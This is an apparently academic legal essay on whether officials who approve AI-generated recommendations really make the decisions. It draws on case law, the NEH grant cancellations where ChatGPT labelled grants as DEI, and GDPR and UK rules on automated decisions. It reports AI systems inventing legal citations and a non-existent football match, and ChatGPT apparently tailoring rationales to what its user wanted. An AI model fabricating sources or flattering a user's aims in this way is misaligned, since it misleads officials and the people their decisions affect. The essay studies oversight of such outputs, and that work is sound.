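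Someone who assists a decision-maker can also end up making the decision. *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* (Isdale, 2023) summarises *Davis v Minister for Immigration*, in which departmental officers made decisions that the law reserved for the minister. Following his instructions, they filtered requests for his help and turned away those they did not think exceptional. A system that forwards only some files to the benefits officer and closes the rest would have the same defect if the law reserved the decision for her.

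### Whether a decision needs a mental process

Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, includes among the questions raised by automation whether administrative decisions require human cognition at all. An Australian court had to answer a version of this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and the Tax Office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid it, but the Tax Office then told him that he still owed interest. An official had produced the letter by entering details into a template program, and had not decided to waive anything.

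Two of the three judges agreed with the Tax Office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only the expression. Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and thought it would undermine good administration if an authority could disown an official letter because of what an employee had or had not thought.

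Under the majority's test, an officer who approves files without reading them probably still makes a decision. The officer who clicks "approve" on forty files means to approve whatever is in the queue, which is a conclusion of a sort, whereas the tax official never intended to waive the interest. The officer has made a decision but has no reasons for it that concern this man. The consequences in *Pintarich* also favour Kerr's view, because the authority benefited from its own employee's lack of thought. If the system had sent out "grant" by mistake, the benefits agency could use the same argument to take the money back.

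Some statutes establish who legally made a decision without supplying a basis for it. Australia's Migration Act treats some decisions by computer programs as the minister's own, and the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

A US court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds that the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would not let them exchange the shares on the same terms as other holders. The Commission based its order on court decisions about managers' duties that it considered settled, but the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the order. The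 Commission's lawyers also defended the order as a product of its expertise in such reorganisations. The Court rejected this defence because the Commission had not given that reason when it made the order.

The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule still mattered, even though the result was the same, because it made the Commission, which had the power to decide when its lawyers did not, decide the case on the new grounds.

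The English counterpart is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). A man who had left his home in Greece with his family applied to the council for housing, saying that his wife's relatives had harassed them. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. In the court case, the official who had made the decision swore that he had accepted the man's story and had refused because the family could reasonably have stayed anyway. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this new explanation. An official may clarify reasons afterwards, or correct a slip such as a missing word, but may not replace the original reasons with different ones.

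The Court of Appeal did not have to conclude that the official was lying. A person defending a decision has a strong incentive to remember a better reason for it, and the participants who explained their choice of the wrong photograph show that people can do this sincerely. The family had also brought their case to challenge the reason they were given. Under this rule, if the man in the benefits case proves that the £600 was a loan repayment, the agency can't defend the refusal by claiming that the officer had also thought the man's wages were too high, and would have to decide again.

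The rules in *Chenery* and *Ermakov* both measure time from the decision. Under misled approval, the stated reason is an after-the-fact justification of the recommendation, but it exists before the officer signs, so neither rule would exclude it as a reason for the decision. The rules are effective against an agency that goes back to the software for a new rationale after the claimant has appealed, and this will matter more as such rationales come to take almost no effort to produce. But making the agency reconsider is less useful if it runs the program again and signs the result.

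### Judgments and awards that AI may have drafted

Judges and arbitrators face a stricter standard than ministers because people expect them to do their own reasoning. In three recent cases, the evidence of what AI had contributed ranged from inference to full disclosure.

Osman, a company that runs a care home in Montreal, claimed about $1.2 million from the local health authority for 23 months in which it had beds available but received no payment. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but Osman gave notice almost three years after the authority's final refusal. In August 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. He relied on one academic article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award, and nobody has been able to find any of them.

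The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) set the award aside. This was unusual, because Quebec courts may not review whether an arbitrator was right, and even a legally weak award stands unless it has one of a short list of defects. Using AI is not on the list, but failing to follow the arbitration procedure is. Justice Sheehan reasoned that the parties had chosen one person from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's decision. The judge also reasoned that an arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret, and that people who try to write down their reasons often discover that their first impression was wrong. The arbitrator therefore could not delegate the writing, though he could use clerks, researchers and translation aids if he remained responsible for the text.

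It was well established that the cited authorities did not exist. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that there was no such arbitral award. The judge had to infer that the arbitrator had used AI and delegated his authority. The health authority argued that the court should not draw these inferences without an expert witness, but the judge applied the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result, because every authority on which he based his own reasoning was fictitious. The judgment does not identify the tool or describe what anyone asked it to do.

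The inference that the arbitrator delegated his decision is weaker than the finding about the citations. The invented authorities show that he did not check them, but he could still have decided for himself, after half a day of argument, that three years was too late, and then asked a program for some law to put in the award. In that case, the award would misstate the basis for his decision, but he would have made the decision himself. The Quebec Superior Court had less need to separate these possibilities because it had held that writing the reasons is part of deciding.

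The arbitrator's decision had legal support. Justice Sheehan cited a Court of Appeal judgment that had enforced a 120-day notice clause, and he rejected Osman's argument that the shorter time limit was contrary to public policy. So there may well have been a reason that justified the award, but the arbitrator had not given it. Another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way, and the judge thought that proper checking might have led this arbitrator to change his mind. The judge ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

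Commentators have sometimes described the ruling as broader than it is. In an account published on Mondaq, a law firm treated the arbitrator's reliance on AI as fact and wrote that adjudicators may not leave drafting to any AI device. But Justice Sheehan wrote that other awards with wrong references or AI drafting need not fail, for instance if the use was minimal or concerned a minor point. He also distinguished two Canadian immigration cases in which officers had used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, because the evidence there was that the officers had made the decisions.

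South African judges found similar signs of AI in July 2026 but drew a more cautious conclusion. In *FJL v TGO*, separated parents disagreed about whether to move their children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ruled that the children should stay where they were while the father sought permission to appeal, and three judges upheld that ruling. According to ITWeb, Justice Ingrid Opperman noted 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a case that does not exist. She called AI the "most plausible explanation", certainly for the invented case, but made no finding that anyone had used it.

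Her other comments on the subject are therefore conditional. If a machine had really made the decision, that would have breached the constitutional right to have a court decide a dispute in a fair public hearing. She wrote that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view, and that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent". She sent her judgment to the body that investigates lawyers' misconduct. The mother still won, because the three judges had considered the matter and agreed with the result. Justice Sheehan could not say the same of the arbitrator. He observed that on an ordinary appeal or judicial review, a correct or reasonable decision might be upheld despite the same fault.

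In the third case, *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), the judge disclosed his use of AI himself. Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tax Tribunal wrote that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's own secure system, to summarise the papers. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them, and had not used AI for legal research. The application concerned the disclosure of documents in a tax appeal. He decided it without a hearing, from the parties' written submissions, and did not have to assess any witness's honesty. He wrote that the decision was his alone, and that a fair reader should be able to see that he had exercised independent judgement.

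His account is plausible, and it shows the parties where to look for errors, since they can compare the decision with their own submissions. But they can't tell how far the summaries shaped his view of the case before he checked them. The experiments in which people looked less at the evidence when they saw an AI's rationale suggest that this could happen even to a careful reader. A judge who reads the papers before asking for a summary, much as the officer does under independent agreement, would leave less room for doubt.

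### Inquiring into the system

An officer who defers has no opinion about the deposits, so the legal test might be whether she or her agency had good enough grounds for trusting the system. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this is already the test in English law. He relies on a duty to inquire named after *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1977).

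Tameside's council had agreed to turn its selective grammar schools into comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils in a hurry, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister said the council was behaving unreasonably and ordered it to go ahead with the original plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

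Huq's argument is roughly this.

1. Officials must take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a rational decision.
2. What they need depends on the power they are using and the circumstances in which they use it.
3. If an authority relies heavily on an AI recommendation, whether the system is suitable and reliable can become central to the decision.
4. So reasonable inquiry can extend to the system as well as to the facts of the individual case, and should go further the more the authority relies on it.

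The usual objection to such arguments is that the duty is weak. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire, and that a judge can intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer review where important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the standard is adequate, because what a rational authority needs to know already varies with the circumstances. *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) supports his view. The Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty by never trying to satisfy itself that its facial recognition software was free of racial or sex bias. The equality duty is statutory and stricter, but the ruling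 shows that judges are willing to ask what an authority knows about its software.

On the existing standard, the argument would probably succeed against an agency that bought the system and never tested it. It would be much harder to use against the agency in the benefits case, because few judges would call it irrational to rely on the recheck by its senior staff. But that recheck could miss the problem under misled approval. Staff who look only at whether each result was correct will agree with every refusal of someone over the limit, even if a neighbour in the same circumstances gets a grant. To detect the postcode's effect, the agency would have to change the address on some files and run them again. It is uncertain whether *Tameside* requires this test, but it takes so little effort that an agency with some warning of the problem would struggle to explain why it had not tried it.

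The width of the officer's discretion matters too. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider a discretion is, the more important it is to have the relevant information. An income limit leaves very little discretion, but deciding whether a claimant had a "good reason" for applying late leaves a good deal, so an agency should know more about a system that advises on late applications. In a November 2025 lecture that covered machine learning, Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court examined how far judicial review is currently suited to scrutinising official uses of AI (Sales 2025). Huq's proposal has the advantage that a court could adopt it without a new statute.

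### A human report and a generated one

Suppose a junior colleague and an AI system each give the benefits officer an identical page recommending refusal. If she checks the page against the bank statements, the deposits are her reason, whoever wrote it. An AI-generated report is therefore analogous to an adviser's report when the question is whether she endorsed the reasoning.

The case for attributing adopted reasoning to an official is weaker when she takes some of it on trust, as most readers of reports do most of the time. A planning officer who writes that a new wall will not darken the house next door has usually visited the house, has a professional duty to be honest about it, and can answer questions at the meeting. The councillors rely on all of this when they adopt the sentence. A generated report may contain the same sentence even though nobody has looked at the house. Detail is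 also weaker evidence of work than it was until recently, when a lawyer who cited five authorities had normally at least seen them.

Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* reports that the West Midlands police intelligence behind a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at a match in Birmingham in November 2025 referred to an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. Microsoft's Copilot had invented it. The invented match was one detail in a larger dossier that had other problems, but anyone reading the dossier would have assumed a police officer had found it and trusted it accordingly. A rule based only on the name on the report would treat it as an ordinary human adviser's work.

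Reports written by people have hidden causes too. A planning officer may recommend approval because the council leader wants the building, and then find respectable planning reasons for it. Courts have tolerated this for decades, and an AI system's hidden causes are at least easier to test for. But with an AI system, nobody vouches for what it writes and faces consequences if it is false. In *Baker*, only the rule about bias required such a person, and that rule refers to immigration officers. A court would have to extend the rule to apply it to a system's notes, though it could reach much the same result by holding that the notes are the reasons and that the reasons are defective.

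South African law has a good test for human assistants that works equally well for software. In 1999, a trainee lawyer wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award, following the arbitrator's views and directions, and the arbitrator then revised it substantially. The losing party complained that the arbitrator had delegated his role. According to the former trainee's account in ITWeb, the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role, and said the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The order of events matters most. This arbitrator formed a view and then had someone write it up, while a person approving an AI system's draft usually sees it before forming any view.

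The parties' consent can change what counts as proper help. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an "AI Arbitrator" for small construction disputes that need no witnesses. The software summarises both sides' submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the software drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and finalise. The parties' check addresses the condition in *McQueen* that a summary must be accurate and full, because they know best what is missing. A benefits agency could similarly send claimants its summary of their evidence before anyone decides. The man in the benefits case could then point out the loan letter, although he still could not learn about the postcode.

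Overworked officials are unlikely to do all this checking themselves. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who has defended some rubber-stamping as a way to get decent decisions without using too many resources. The paper suggests that AI could supply the recommendations to be stamped, but also that officials may have a duty to think that they cannot delegate. An agency might try to address both concerns by having a named caseworker check and sign each generated report before it goes to the approver. The report would then have an author who could answer questions about it. But if the caseworker also signs without reading, the letter will carry two people's authority even though nobody has looked at the bank statements.

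## A test case: the humanities grants cancelled in 2025

In April 2025, more than 1,400 American scholars, museums and other organisations received letters cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. The letters carried the name of the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, but he had not written or signed them. He had objected to many of the cancellations and did not know that ChatGPT had supplied some of the reasons. The grantees sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*, and Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* traces the decision from the first staff ratings to the typed signature.

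### How the cancellations happened

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to these subjects, or "N/A" if they saw no connection.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or the humanities before. That day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million left to pay that could "presumably be clawed back". The next day, the agency sent them its staff's ratings. Fox marked the grants that staff had flagged as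 DEI, and used ChatGPT to look for more among those rated N/A.

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation, and be under 120 characters in total. The full prompt, which the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) published with the plaintiffs' evidence, also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Whatever his purpose, that instruction would make it harder to notice that an explanation rested only on a short description. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any grant applications.

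Almost anything can "relate at all" to DEI, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the laws of ancient Rome, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Fox copied its explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to McDonald without telling him where the explanations came from.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that there was no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. The next morning, McDonald recommended sparing the projects whose rationales showed no DEI component, since there was no justification for cancelling them. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed "/s/ Michael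 McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency's usual email system.

The letters did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the previous administration. One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that it failed to comply with its own terms, and that the agency was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. It also cited an executive order that supposedly required NEH to stop everything the law did not oblige it to do. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that order does not mention NEH.

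### From 27 documents to about 3,700

When an American court reviews an agency's decision, it normally works from the administrative record, which should contain everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH. They did not show who had chosen which grants to cancel or by what criteria, and none revealed the use of AI.

In December 2025, McMahon held that this was not the whole record and ordered the government to complete it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that in February 2026 she was still ordering the government to hand over documents by the following Monday, "even if Monday is a federal holiday". The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and his deputy under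 oath, which courts seldom allow.

McMahon's rulings show the effect of the new evidence. In July 2025, before she had seen any of it, she thought the grantees were likely to win their claim that the cancellations violated their freedom of speech. But they had not yet shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. The early evidence suggested why the government had cancelled the grants, but not who had made the decision. In May 2026, the grantees won on both claims.

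McMahon relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York*, which concerned a citizenship question on the census. Documents in that case showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it before the voting-rights reason appeared. The Supreme Court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons alongside the stated one, and that this alone does not make a decision unlawful. A stated reason is contrived if the evidence as a whole shows that it does not explain the decision. The law requires "genuine justifications for important decisions", and reviewing a contrived one would be an "empty ritual". But a court can compare the stated reason with the real one only if it can see the material the officials worked from.

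The NEH letters might well fail this test. DOGE had not investigated whether any grantee had broken the terms of a grant, so there was no basis for citing violations as a reason. The statement about furthering the president's agenda is harder to call false, because it is vague enough to cover almost any motive. McMahon did not decide whether the letters failed the test, which applies to claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear such claims about cancelled grants. She cited *Department of Commerce* to explain why the government had to complete the record, but decided the case on constitutional grounds and DOGE's lack of authority.

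Even the larger record has gaps. McDonald had set his messages on the Signal app to delete automatically after a few days, and Fox and Cavanaugh also used the app. McMahon refused to penalise the government for the lost messages because the plaintiffs had won without them and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

### Who had authority and who decided

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, who must normally hear from a council of 26 private citizens first. The rules for grants already awarded also refer to the chair and deal with individual grantees who fail to do what they were paid for. No statute gave DOGE any power over the grants. The executive orders gave it only an advisory role, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that its authority was "purely advisory".

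McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon held that no reasonable person could accept this in light of the documents. McDonald had described the decision as DOGE's in his own email, Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled him, and he could not explain why some grants survived when similar ones did not. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". The cancellations had no legal effect because Fox and Cavanaugh, who had no authority to cancel the grants, had made the decision instead of McDonald, who did.

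McDonald did not object to all of the cancellations. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he told Fox on 31 March that NEH had been preparing to cancel the grants its own staff had flagged, but understood that DOGE would do so. He might therefore have cancelled those grants himself. But even if he agreed with cancelling them, he left the decision to DOGE, whereas under independent agreement the benefits officer still makes the decision herself.

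### What the cancellations were based on

McMahon found that DOGE cancelled some grants because it associated them with DEI and others because the Biden administration had awarded them, and that both grounds violated the First Amendment. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. He and Fox treated the remaining Biden-era grants as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities.

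McMahon wrote that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants because they were marked as DEI, "on that basis and that basis alone". This is hard to reconcile with her other findings that those grants also dated from the Biden years and that DOGE had presumed against all grants from those years since its first day at the agency. It seems more accurate to say that DOGE had two grounds for cancelling many of them, each sufficient on its own. The difference had no legal consequence, because both grounds were unlawful. It would matter in the benefits office case, where the deposits are a lawful ground for refusing the man even if the postcode is not.

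McDonald's email of 1 April was rather like the dispositional test, because in it he challenged DOGE's reason for some of the cancellations. He told Fox and Cavanaugh that some of the rationales showed no connection to DEI. They cancelled the grants anyway, so either they were no longer relying on the rationales or they did not believe him.

Fox's testimony supports the second possibility for at least some grants. ChatGPT had marked as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people in Louisiana in 1873. Fox agreed and explained, "It's focused on a singular race." But he was answering almost ten months later, with ChatGPT's rationale in front of him, so this may not have been his reason at the time. The spreadsheets are better evidence of his reasons because he made them before the cancellations.

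### What difference ChatGPT's answers made

According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, the figure of 1,057 combines the grants that staff flagged with roughly 440 that Fox added using ChatGPT, so it is not the number of grants that ChatGPT selected. The first number in the table is 1,057 minus the roughly 440 that Fox added.

| Grants | Approximate number | What DOGE did |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw a connection to DEI or a related subject | 620 | Cancelled them |
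| Staff saw no connection, but ChatGPT answered "Yes" | 440 | Cancelled them |
| Neither staff nor ChatGPT flagged them | 400 | Kept about 40 and cancelled the rest |

ChatGPT's answers were unnecessary for the first group because Fox accepted the staff's ratings as enough. He even marked as DEI some grants that the staff had rated low.

ChatGPT could have made a difference in the second group, because its "Yes" excluded a grant from the list of those to keep. McMahon noted that neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT had answered "No" for all 440, they would have joined the third group, of which DOGE kept about one in ten. At that rate, DOGE would have kept about 44 and cancelled the other 396 as Biden-era grants. The outcome was therefore probably overdetermined for most of the grants that ChatGPT marked.

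The staff's N/A ratings support this conclusion. McDonald told DOGE that the agency considered the N/A projects harmless, and it cancelled nearly all of them, including those on which ChatGPT agreed with the staff. A judgment by the staff or ChatGPT that a grant had nothing to do with DEI gave it very little protection.

The estimate of 44 is rough, because DOGE did not choose which grants to keep at random. Most of those it kept were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and of Einstein. McDonald and his deputy could propose saving only grants that were about the American Revolution or whose loss would reflect badly on the administration. The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise old concert broadcasts, including one from 4 July 1976 that celebrated the country's bicentennial. If ChatGPT had not marked the grants as DEI, the orchestra's might have qualified,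 but the one for the history of plastics probably would not have.

The estimate also assumes that DOGE would have cancelled the unmarked grants regardless of ChatGPT's output. The "Biden Grants" spreadsheet supports this, since Cavanaugh sent it on his first day at the agency. But according to the memorandum, he and Fox turned to the unmarked grants only after they had finished the DEI list, and having hundreds of ready-made reasons may have made it easier to cancel more. The numbers also don't match exactly. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT, but the last two groups contain only about 840 grants. He may have submitted some that staff had already flagged.

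### Whether ChatGPT was a separate actor

According to McMahon, the government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. The words she quotes from its brief are milder, describing Fox as using ChatGPT only to bring out context and to "inform" the DEI rationale. That wording could also mean that ChatGPT was a minor aid and Fox made up his own mind, which would tie the classifications more closely to the government.

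McMahon rejected any separation between the two. She compared the argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to lawyers blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in their briefs. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion, and copied the answers into its lists without any real check on whether they made sense. She held that the government makes an AI system's classifications its own when it adopts them in its official actions, and that it can't treat the output as the act of an independent party who intervened.

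This approach avoids the difficulty in the employment cases, where a court has to find a person with a forbidden motive. A government that classifies people by race must pass a very demanding test to justify doing so, whatever its motive. McMahon therefore did not have to decide whether Fox was prejudiced or whether ChatGPT could be.

McMahon's account of why ChatGPT answered as it did is less well supported. She wrote that hundreds of rationales make clear that it marked grants solely because of a protected trait such as race or sex. But the prompt required the answer first and the explanation second, so the explanation may justify a "Yes" that had another cause. McMahon herself suspected that ChatGPT had supplied rationales to fit what it inferred Fox wanted.

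Her comparison of two projects for veterans is better evidence. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences and "No" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. The projects differ in other ways too, so a proper test would change only the veterans' ancestry in one description and submit it again. The ruling does not depend on that test's result, because DOGE had adopted the rationales whether or not they were faithful.

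### An approver who neither decided nor knew

McDonald fits none of the five versions of the benefits case, in which the officer makes the decision, however carelessly, and knows that the recommendation came from a system. McDonald only let others use his name, and he testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

If he had instead believed the rationales, assumed that a colleague had written them, and ordered the cancellations himself, the problem of DOGE's authority would largely have disappeared. McMahon's reasoning suggests that the classifications would still have been the government's, since its official would have adopted them. But the people in her case had written the prompt and knew what they were looking for, so a court could reach a different conclusion about an official who adopted the answers without knowing where they came from.

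Misled approval would be harder still, because the postcode is hidden from the benefits officer, whereas Fox put the forbidden criterion into the prompt and it appeared openly in many of the rationales. McMahon did not have to decide whether an agency that adopts a system's output also adopts a hidden cause of that output. But she faulted DOGE because Fox had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT would not discriminate by race, which suggests that ignorance would not always excuse an agency.

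She also did not hold that officials are forbidden to use ChatGPT to review grants. She treated the ratings by NEH's own staff as part of the same unlawful process. Fox would have had the same legal problems if he had read all 1,162 descriptions himself and applied the same criterion.

The ruling comes from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. In August 2025, the American Council of Learned Societies appealed an earlier order that had dismissed its wider claims about the dismantling of the agency. McMahon's May 2026 order requires the government to withdraw the letters but not to pay the grants immediately, and grantees who want to enforce a right to payment may have to sue in a different court. NEH can still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant. The government must also notify every affected grantee of the opinion, where they can read the reasons the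 letters left out.

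## When the law requires a human-approved decision to be explained

The NEH grantees learned why they had lost their money only after they sued and a judge made the government hand over thousands of documents. Few people could do that over a refused benefit or loan. Data protection law gives some of them a right to an explanation without a lawsuit, but mainly when no human really took part in the decision. An approver's signature can therefore remove the right, and courts and regulators have had to work out how much the approver must do for that to happen.

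### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

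In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union did not let the agency avoid Article 22 on that ground.

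1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.
3. Where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself a decision, and no human takes part in producing it.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA reached the score.

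As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on the factual finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals. Such a pattern is reasonable evidence of reliance when a bank knows little else about an applicant, but weaker evidence in a benefits office, where the officer has the whole file. Suppose officers refuse 96 of every 100 claims that the system recommends refusing. They might all be deferring to the system, or all reading the bank statements first and reaching the same result independently. An experiment with hidden recommendations would help to distinguish these two explanations.

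The ruling also concerns general practice. In his opinion on the case, discussed in *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the Advocate General referred to lenders' drawing strongly on the score as a "consistent practice". If one officer defers to the system while her colleagues check every file, her deference may not be enough to make the system's recommendations count as decisions. The man she refused would do better to argue that nobody had really decided his own case.

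### Uber's human reviewers

Four Uber drivers made that argument in Amsterdam. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through its app. Uber told the court that its software, which applied dozens of rules, only flagged suspected fraud, and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. Under Uber's internal protocols, the team had to examine other facts as well as the software's signal.

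A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021, which EU Law Analysis (2021) relates to a Dutch civil procedure rule on uncontested statements. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes what counted against the company: Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, its messages to the three drivers did not specify what they had done, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked for their side. According to Biber, the court also noted that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber's own privacy statement described such closures as automated. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

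The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and its message to him described his conduct, so the court found it plausible that a human had really been involved.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) objects that an outsider can almost never prove that a human made a decision. Proof is difficult, but the Amsterdam court did not need to know what the two reviewers had been thinking. It expected Uber to explain what they had contributed, and held the lack of an explanation against the company. A benefits agency would struggle to explain what an officer contributed by approving forty files with one click.

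The interview is less convincing as evidence, because a company could interview every driver and never change a decision. BDK Advokati's comment on the ruling gives a better test, which is whether the reviewer is authorised and competent to change the decision. An agency could support its case by producing files in which its officers had changed the decision.

In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over its use of automated decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the case, reports that the authority found no human intervention in some account closures. These were temporary closures for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent closures for low customer ratings. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to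 Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, and British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their finances.

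The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to approve, reject or otherwise affect them. If an officer approves every file in her queue without reading it, her decisions would not count as entirely automated under this test, because she had the opportunity to reject each one. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that a chance to intervene is not enough for a benefits agency.

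The Act also allows most solely automated decisions that the old law prohibited, but the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, so an agency would need to take more care when automating a decision about whether illness excused a late claim than one about bank deposits.

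The ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, human involvement must be active and genuine. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. That might allow a claimant to argue, as OQ did, that the real decision came before the human's part. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

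Deference is the hardest of the five versions to classify under this test. The officer sees the recommendation before it takes effect, can reject it, and has a sensible reason for accepting it. But she has considered only the system's track record, and would have accepted its recommendation on any other file. She seems to have been involved more in choosing a policy of trusting the system than in deciding this man's claim. A tribunal could disagree, and the government could settle the point itself, because the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

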